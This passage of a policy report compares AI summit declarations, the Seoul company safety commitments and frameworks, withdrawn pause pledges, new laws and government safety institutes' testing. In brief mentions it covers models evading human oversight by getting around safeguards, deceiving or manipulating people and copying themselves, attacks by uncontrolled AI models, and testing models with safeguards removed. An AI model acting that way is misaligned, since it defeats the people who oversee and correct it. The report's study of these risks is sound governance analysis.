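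China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is more significant, because China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at ministerial level. Brazil and Ireland had done the same and are also missing from the statement. Mexico and New Zealand are listed for the first time.

The list of signatories doesn't explain why a country is missing. Ireland's absence is unlikely to have been a protest, since it belongs to the EU, which endorsed the statement. A government may also need more time to sign. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration only in October 2024, five months after it had endorsed the follow-up in Seoul. China's absence looks more deliberate than Ireland's, because the ministers went further on subjects that a government might want to keep to itself. For instance, they accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries,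 and planned to share test data through their institutes. This explanation is a guess based on the statement's wording. The leaders' reference to "democratic values" can't explain China's absence, since the ministers didn't repeat it.

The ministerial statement contains the most exact description of severe risk in any of the six sets of texts. The ministers recognised that a model might help people outside government develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. The distinction is useful because a model may be able to deceive its operators but rarely do so, and a tester needs to find out both whether it can and how often it does.

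They then described how to turn this concern into a rule. Governments would work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They recorded "the ambition of developing proposals" on both before the Paris summit, about nine months later.

This is the closest thing to a deadline for action on severe risk in any of the texts. It was still modest, because governments would have had to write the proposals, agree on them and apply them before a threshold affected any company. The leaders only noted the companies' own Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also dealt with thresholds.

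The three countries' missing endorsements matter more because this text is the most detailed international description of losing control of an AI system. China, one of the three, is home to many of the strongest AI developers outside the United States, so its government is one of the two best able to prevent such a loss of control.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

China endorsed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, issued at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not.

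The signatories of the Paris statement wanted AI to be ethical, safe and based on human rights, and they stressed the urgency of reducing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI abilities. They also addressed energy use and jobs. They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but they did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. They also did not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for by then.

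Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. Business Standard reported 58 countries, the EU and the African Union. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a later count of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. The early and later figures would both be correct if governments kept signing after the summit, as they did after Bletchley Park.

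In a brief explanation of Britain's position, a government spokesperson said the statement didn't offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security, implying that Britain wanted a stronger text.

The American reasons are less clear. The closest thing to a public explanation is JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. If that was the reason, the US was worried about what governments might do in the name of safety or fairness, although the statement itself imposed no regulation. The two governments therefore appear to have declined to sign for nearly opposite reasons.

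A year later, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has no more practical content on global governance than the Paris statement and only a short passage on security. This casts some doubt on Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris, since the same lack of substance should have kept it from endorsing the New Delhi text. British ministers may have lowered their expectations in the meantime. They may also have preferred, in February 2025, not to endorse a text that a new American administration had rejected.

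In the American case, the comparison suggests that the wording mattered. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both prominent in the Paris title, do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, and neither does "human rights". The New Delhi Declaration does refer to respect for "national sovereignty", a phrase that is absent from the Bletchley and Seoul texts and was used again in the Carolina Principles. These differences could reflect an American objection to the Paris wording, or the Indian host's removal of whatever any large country disliked.

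### Seven themes and 91 endorsements in New Delhi

India organised its declaration around seven "Chakras", or pillars. They cover skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. The Embassy of India in Belgrade published the full text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The 2026 declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its closest passage is on "secure and trusted AI", where one phrase resembles a phrase in the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration. The 2023 signatories called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". The 2026 signatories noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important", and they recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry.

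The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The governments took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI, a voluntary collection of successful uses, a voluntary network of scientific institutions and several similar projects. One of these, the Trusted AI Commons, could help with risk. It is meant to gather technical tools, tests and good practices that any country can adapt, which might be useful to a small government with no testing institute. But the declaration includes no budget, staff or deadline for it.

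Reported endorsements of the declaration range from 88 to 91, mostly because the reports were made on different dates. The Indian government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the minister's breakdown of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

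The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. It also identifies the organisations as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives another figure, "89 countries and the EU", which matches the final total once the UN agency is added.

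The countries that endorsed the New Delhi text include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with three at Bletchley Park, but South Africa did not.

### The Carolina Principles

The Carolina Principles cover a technology's path from research through testing and sale to everyday use, and each of their three parts opens with "We aim to". They apply to emerging technologies in general and do not use the terms "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The ministers issued them with a longer statement, published by the G20 (2026), that does mention AI.

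The third part matters most for a government deciding how to regulate AI. The ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules first, so a medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a banking regulator with AI in lending. They want new rules to cover only "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address. They also want governments to weigh the harm of adopting a technology late, which is a fair point, since patients are worse off when a useful diagnostic tool reaches them two years later than it could have.

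This approach works best for a product with one purpose, but frontier models have many. No sector regulator is obviously responsible for a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer, two of the dangers ministers described in Seoul. A government could reasonably treat these as novel considerations and write new rules for them without departing from the principles.

Neither the published G20 agreement nor the accompanying statement advises against new regulatory bodies, although The Star and other outlets reported that the agreement did, and it is widely known for that advice. The reports may reflect how American officials presented the agreement, or they may be summarizing the preference for existing regulators. That preference makes a new regulator less likely, but a government that wanted one could still argue that it was filling a gap.

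It is also unclear exactly who agreed. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that "all 20 countries" had, as quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), but the G20 has 21 members. The text opens in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" without listing them, so it doesn't show whether every member attended. China and Russia were among the supporters, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the meeting, *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The G20's leaders have not yet adopted the principles.

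The ministers knew about the more serious risks. InfoCom reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned the meeting about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled AI models and called for close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, urged governments to regulate actual harm rather than hypothetical risks. In the accompanying statement, the ministers referred to risks only in general terms and affirmed that consumers would decide through competition which AI models best met their needs. Consumers can judge whether a model writes good emails, but they are badly placed to judge whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen.

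### Lost purpose or wider legitimacy

The AI summits arguably lost their purpose as they grew. Britain called the first one to discuss dangers that other forums were neglecting. By the fourth, the signatories had stopped mentioning those dangers and were dealing with connectivity and job training, which the UN and the OECD already cover. Only the summit texts from 2023 and 2024 address loss of control.

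The other reading is that the summits gained legitimacy. At Bletchley Park, 28 governments, most of them rich or large, discussed a technology that affects nearly 200 countries. A government with an unreliable power grid and no AI companies has little reason to send its best officials to a discussion of frontier models, but it may well send them to discuss affordable computing or the loss of call-centre jobs. These are the main AI issues for most of the newer signatories. The Bletchley signatories had also resolved to include more countries, so later hosts were keeping a commitment when they invited more governments.

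A wider group of governments might eventually help with severe risks too. If only a few countries have rules for dangerous models, a company can move its work elsewhere. If ninety governments that meet regularly on AI agreed on which risks to prevent, they would have a better chance of stopping such moves.

The texts do not strongly support the assumption in both readings that a larger group has to settle for weaker wording on risk. The G20 is smaller than the group at Bletchley Park, yet its leaders and ministers left out catastrophic harm in both 2023 and 2026. The 27 countries in the Seoul ministerial statement were more precise about risk than the ten whose leaders had met the day before. The UN General Assembly, which has 193 members, had already adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus. The Seoul leaders welcomed that resolution and credited it with a shared understanding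 of the need for safeguards.

As the group grew, the summits also changed hosts, and each host set its own agenda. Between Seoul and Paris, the United States elected a president who wanted less regulation of AI. There are too few declarations to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of growth. But the change in American policy seems a more likely cause of the missing safety language than the arrival of Botswana or Fiji, which had no evident reason to remove it.

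The critics are therefore right about how the wording changed, but probably wrong if they blame the number of countries. The claim about legitimacy is harder to assess. More governments took part, including many that Britain had not invited, and that has some value whatever they signed. But the text they endorsed contains no requests or requirements for the companies that build frontier models. Backing a limit that some of those companies opposed would be a large further step, and the 91 endorsements give little indication of how many governments would take it.

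The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a fair test of whether the years spent on access and development helped to build a larger coalition. They will have helped if most of the New Delhi signatories accept a text that again describes severe risks. If the signatories accept only a text that omits those risks, the extra signatures will have added little on this subject.

### What the texts show about intentions

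A declaration shows what every signatory was willing to tolerate, not what each of them wanted. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but that isn't evidence that they have a common plan for AI.

Omissions are particularly hard to interpret. The New Delhi Declaration does not use the word "risk", perhaps because one government insisted on removing it, because the host never put it in, or because officials thought "security" covered it. Successive drafts would settle the matter by showing which phrases were added, when they were removed and perhaps at whose request, but governments seldom publish them.

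A declaration also does not show what leaders learned from each other at a summit. The EU's member states, for example, approved the endorsement of the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

A government may also act more firmly than its texts suggest. InfoCom, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American officials examine the most powerful AI models before release under a voluntary arrangement, and that the government temporarily halted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 for security reasons. Less than three months later, the same government was promoting the Carolina Principles, which on their own give the impression that it saw no special danger in frontier models.

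Promises are better evidence of intention when they require a government to give something up or when it can visibly fail to keep them, as with a budget, a law or a deadline. The texts contain very few such promises. The Seoul ministers' plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds, though weakly worded, is one of the most useful exceptions, because by February 2025 anyone could ask to see the proposals.

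## Whether governments and companies kept their summit promises

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether G20 members act on what their leaders promise. It chose nine promises from the New Delhi summit of September 2023, including one to "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". In *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) looked for action on this promise over the following 13 months.

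The group scores each member's compliance as -1, 0 or +1. For this promise, a member scored +1 if it had acted both to promote international cooperation and to further discussions on governance, 0 if it had acted only to promote cooperation, and -1 if it had done neither. All 20 members assessed (19 countries and the European Union) scored +1, so the average was 100%.

A member could score +1 with little effort, because a spoken affirmation counted as an action under the group's guidelines and the action didn't have to be new. Argentina's evidence begins with a seminar on web accessibility and AI that it organised with a regional telecoms body ten days after the summit. It also includes the UN General Assembly's consensus resolution on AI of March 2024, which every other G20 country could have cited too.

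A government would have scored -1 only if it had stayed away from almost every international discussion of AI for more than a year. A government that spent that year negotiating technical standards got the same score as one that sent an official to a conference. A government could have got that score even if its ministers had forgotten the promise, so the score can't show whether the New Delhi summit changed what anyone did. The leaders also said they would cooperate to "mitigate risks", but a member could earn +1 without reducing any risk.

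This is mostly the leaders' fault, since Raina and Batra could only score what the leaders had promised. The same scale is more informative when a promise has a date and a result outsiders can see.

### The risk thresholds that governments left unfinished

Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer or government would act. The UK government called the plan a first step in a wider push for global standards in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

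On the Toronto scale, a government would get +1 if it had helped publish proposals by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. It would get 0 for documented work that produced no proposals, and -1 for no documented work. Anyone could apply this test using public documents.

The summits' published documents do not justify scoring any government +1. The Paris statement, the New Delhi Declaration and the Carolina Principles contain no thresholds. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, which would justify a 0 for the governments involved.

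It is hard to blame any one government, because the ministers made the promise jointly and did not assign anyone to write the proposals. France, the next host, had broader plans for its summit, and the United States swore in a new president three weeks before the deadline. A standing body assigned to draft the thresholds might have finished a version despite both changes, though governments could still have rejected it.

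The companies' promises depended partly on this work. In Seoul they had agreed to define their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and to align them with any relevant international agreements. With no agreed threshold to align with, each company decided for itself how much risk was too much. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that there was still no consensus on an acceptable level of risk.

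In Britain, which started the summit series, the government elected in July 2024 said it would regulate the development of the most powerful models, but a year later it had not done so, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers wanted a bill to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

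### What the companies signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

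Governments already had reason to want promises that were easier to check. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Because the frameworks had to be published by a set date, anyone could check whether a company had kept this promise.

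The commitments have eight numbered clauses. Under clause II, a company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under clause IV, the companies promised to continue developing and deploying a model that had crossed a threshold only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

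Clause IV is the strongest promise on severe risk that anyone has made at an AI summit, because a company might have to abandon a product it had spent heavily on building. But it has two weaknesses. The company itself assesses the remaining risk. The companies also said in the introduction to the commitments that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, in which case they would publish their reasons. Read literally, this covers clause IV, so a company could drop its promise to stop, publish an explanation and still claim to be keeping its commitments.

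### Who published a framework

By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR had counted 12 companies with safety frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia.

That leaves six of the original signatories. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. METR did not count either document as a framework for severe risks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing similar.

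So at most ten of the 16 met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind certainly did, since METR had compared their frameworks in August 2024. The timing is less clear for some of the others. The copy of xAI's framework that METR used is labelled a draft and dated 20 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit opened, but xAI may have released an earlier version.

METR also recorded what each framework contained, so the Toronto scoring can be applied to the companies. Suppose a company scores +1 if its framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting both development and deployment, as clauses II and IV require. It scores 0 if its document falls short of this and -1 if it published none. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI then score +1. Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Naver, Samsung and xAI score 0, and the four companies that published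 nothing score -1. The average is about +0.1, compared with +1 for the G20 promise.

The companies did worse than governments because they had promised something they could fail to do, so the result doesn't show that governments are more reliable. The companies' score is also more useful, since it identifies Zhipu and Mistral as companies for governments to press.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger safety practices, was harsher. On 19 February 2025 it reported that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every component of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group counted Meta among the ten, although METR found both thresholds and halting conditions in Meta's framework. METR recorded whether a framework had a given element, while the Midas Project also judged its quality and found the thresholds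 vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. Such grades involve a good deal of opinion, and the group announced them in a press release. Still, at most six companies got full marks in either count.

### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed study comes from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each framework on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

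The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines built up over decades of accidents. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore in measures that at least one AI company has already written into its policy.

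The table shows their scores and METR's counts from March 2025 for the eight clauses. Both cover the same 12 companies, including Magic and Nvidia, and leave out the signatories that published nothing.

| Clause | What the companies promised | What the 12 frameworks contain |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | 9 include a timetable for tests |
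| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | 9 have capability thresholds; every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | 11 describe safeguards for released models; median score for risk treatment 21% |
| IV | Say what happens at a threshold and, in the extreme, stop | 8 have conditions for halting deployment, 7 for halting development |
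| V | Keep improving and monitoring the safeguards | Highest overall score for checking that safeguards still work: 43% |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Median score for governance 20%; 7 companies score zero on internal audit |
| VII | Be open about how they carry out clauses I to VI | Scores for sharing test results run from 0% to 77% |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part | No company scores above 25% for outside input into the design of its tests |

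The gap on clause II has the most serious consequences, because the halting conditions in clause IV depend on clause II's thresholds. A good threshold describes something testers can look for. One of Anthropic's concerned a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Other companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so two honest people could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

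Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack on a large company's well-protected computer network. Stelling and colleagues praised Meta for publishing concrete scenarios, which few of its competitors did. They also noted that Meta reviews its list of dangers only when a model can help carry out a scenario from beginning to end. A model that could do most of the attack, leaving the rest to a competent criminal, might not meet that condition.

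Many of the companies also kept discretion over their biggest decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. An OpenAI committee reviews safety reports and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it. Anthropic agreed to outside reviews about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures had worked. Such flexibility can be sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but it also lets a company do very little without breaking its policy.

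Their scores are also limited because they cover only what companies have written. A company would score well with a strong document that it ignored, and badly with a thin one even if its staff were careful. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also covers research and practice.

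xAI's record shows why a published framework is not enough. Its draft contained specific numerical thresholds. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the usual accompanying report on the model's tests, although it had undertaken to share such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. When xAI published the final version of the framework in August, the thresholds were gone.

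Companies have an uneven record on other voluntary promises as well. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. They relied on what the companies had disclosed about their behaviour, so their study is closer to a test of conduct than SaferAI's. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Some of that may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

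### The end of the pause pledges

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for many of the other frameworks. Its first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

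Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, three days after India published the New Delhi Declaration. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member as saying that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast".

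Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the main reason. He told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued in the new policy that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

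This is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve alone. If four companies are building similar models and one stops, the danger from the other three remains. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and could have foreseen most of this. It also benefits from the conclusion because it can keep selling its newest models. Every developer can make the same argument, and if each will stop only when the others do, none will stop first. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure their risks against their competitors' could all lower their standards together.

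Governments could break this deadlock, because they can require every developer in their territory to stop at the same point. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. The unfinished proposals from Seoul were meant as a step towards such a shared limit. A company that gave up its part of the arrangement could fairly say that governments had already failed to keep theirs.

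Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gained sections in exchange on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, along with recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, after only three revisions in the two years following its first publication. The frequent changes may reflect fast-moving technology, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which promises apply at a given time.

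Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors did. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks met both clauses II and IV in March 2025.

For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mainly on published documents, and five companies also answered a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic risks and chose several reviewers who share its concerns, so the grades are probably stricter than those a random group of experts would give. The finding about pledges depends less on the reviewers'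 opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalised its approach. It told Axios that releasing its models for customers to run and adapt themselves lets them build in the controls they need. This does make the models easier for outsiders to study, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, which could have included this argument.

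A company without a pledge to pause may still pause when it finds something alarming, but outsiders no longer have a way to hold it to that.

### From voluntary documents to law

Legislators were starting to require frameworks while companies were loosening theirs. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (risks large enough to affect society as a whole). A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and must then give the European AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria, as Stelling and colleagues describe.

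California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These laws affect companies like Zhipu and Mistral more than any summit has. A company that ignored its Seoul promise risked some bad publicity, but a company covered by one of the new laws risks a penalty for breaking it, and a regulator is responsible for detecting violations.

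But the laws share a weakness with the Seoul commitments in that developers still write their own frameworks. If a law fines companies for breaking these frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to keep them vague. It is very hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider stopping training at a defined level, but easy if it promised to stop. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation in California. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

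Early signs suggest that companies may keep separate documents for regulators and for the public. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. If that pattern continues, the legal minimum will bind companies more firmly than their voluntary promises but cover less.

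### Promises from New Delhi

The New Delhi summit produced less that anyone can check. *Building Momentum*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and campaigners, identifies two aims from the summit that would need help from companies. One is to use data on how people actually use AI to understand its effects, and the other is to make models work better across languages and cultures.

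Both aims are worthwhile. A labour ministry would learn a lot from data on how many accountants use a model and for which tasks, and a model that is safe in English may behave differently in Hindi or Swahili. But neither aim deals with the severe risks that the Seoul commitments covered. To score progress on these aims, a researcher would need to know which company was to release what data, and by when. Without those details, a company could publish a single chart about its users and claim to have helped, much as Argentina could cite a seminar.

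Shortly after the summit, Partnership on AI promised to track progress on the commitments from all four AI summits and to say "exactly where we stand on implementation". The summits have never assigned anyone to keep this record. Partnership on AI works closely with AI companies, so it will have good access to them, but it may find it awkward to publicly name those that did nothing.

### How much credit the Seoul summit deserves

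Frameworks existed before the Seoul summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, eight months before the summit. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as already having such plans. The British government acknowledged this in its press release from Seoul, which said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

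The earlier summit at Bletchley Park may deserve some credit for the companies' safety policies. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, officials wrote that they had encouraged companies to publish details of their safety policies before the summit. OpenAI sent a paper that included a section on what became its Preparedness Framework. But a company might have carried out the plans it described even without a summit, and Anthropic had published its policy six weeks before the meeting began.

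The evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect comes from the other seven original signatories with frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. No law yet required a framework, and several of the new ones appeared within days or weeks of the Paris summit. The deadline most likely made the companies publish, or at least publish sooner.

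Companies can publish a document without committing to much in it. In SaferAI's study, the seven companies that published after the Seoul summit scored 16% on average, compared with 29% for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had published earlier. Those three may have scored higher because they had more staff working on safety, but a deadline that requires only a document also gives reluctant companies no reason to make demanding commitments.

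The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. This suggests signing may have made a difference, though companies willing to sign were probably also more willing to publish. The commitments may still have had some influence in China, as METR points to an article by the Carnegie think tank on how a set of Chinese industry commitments mirrors them.

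The Seoul summit may also have helped legislators pass AI laws. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Legislators find it easier to require a document when a dozen companies have already written one. They would have had Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks to work from without the summit, so Seoul mainly made writing such frameworks look normal.

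The signing of the Seoul commitments by Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company seemed the most promising part of the agreement at the time, but it proved the least successful. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed their signatures because most of the other leading developers were American. A year and a half after the summit, the SaferAI study still listed all three among the signatories that had not published a framework.

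## The AI safety institutes and their joint tests

The safety frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit describe tests that the companies run on their own models. A government that relied on those tests alone would have to trust what the companies reported. An AI safety institute gives the government staff who can run their own tests and tell ministers what they found.

### From Bletchley Park to a network of ten

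Ritchie and colleagues trace Britain's institute to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which strengthened doubts about leaving AI to existing regulators. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, about six weeks before Rishi Sunak said Britain would host a summit. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious security risks, not bias or free speech. The institute, known as AISI, is a directorate of the government's technology department.

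The Biden administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the renaming as a pivot away from safety.

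A new name doesn't show how much of the work has changed. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities it runs on testing AI. The consortium still has groups working on AI's risks and on chemical and biological security. It had grown to about 280 members, but FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders have little to compare the new work with.

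Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, after leaders at the Seoul summit had said they wanted one. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is a member although it did not endorse the leaders' text in Seoul. Germany and Italy endorsed the text but have no seats separate from the EU's.

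After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, this network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026.

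The new name is clumsy but fairly accurate, since members work out together how to test a model and leave each government to decide whether it is safe enough. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper records. Members are due to work next on guidance about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

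### How an institute tests a model

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the large developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The developer may supply a version from before the public release, or one with its safeguards switched off. Staff need a version that doesn't refuse requests to find out the most a model can do. A public model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and a criminal who steals the model or gets around its refusals could use that ability.

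They then choose tasks. For cybersecurity, AISI has a set of short, self-contained exercises and several larger "ranges", which are simulated company networks. To compare models with people, it estimates how long an expert would need for each short exercise. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its staff timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI can then describe a model by the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that was 16 minutes.

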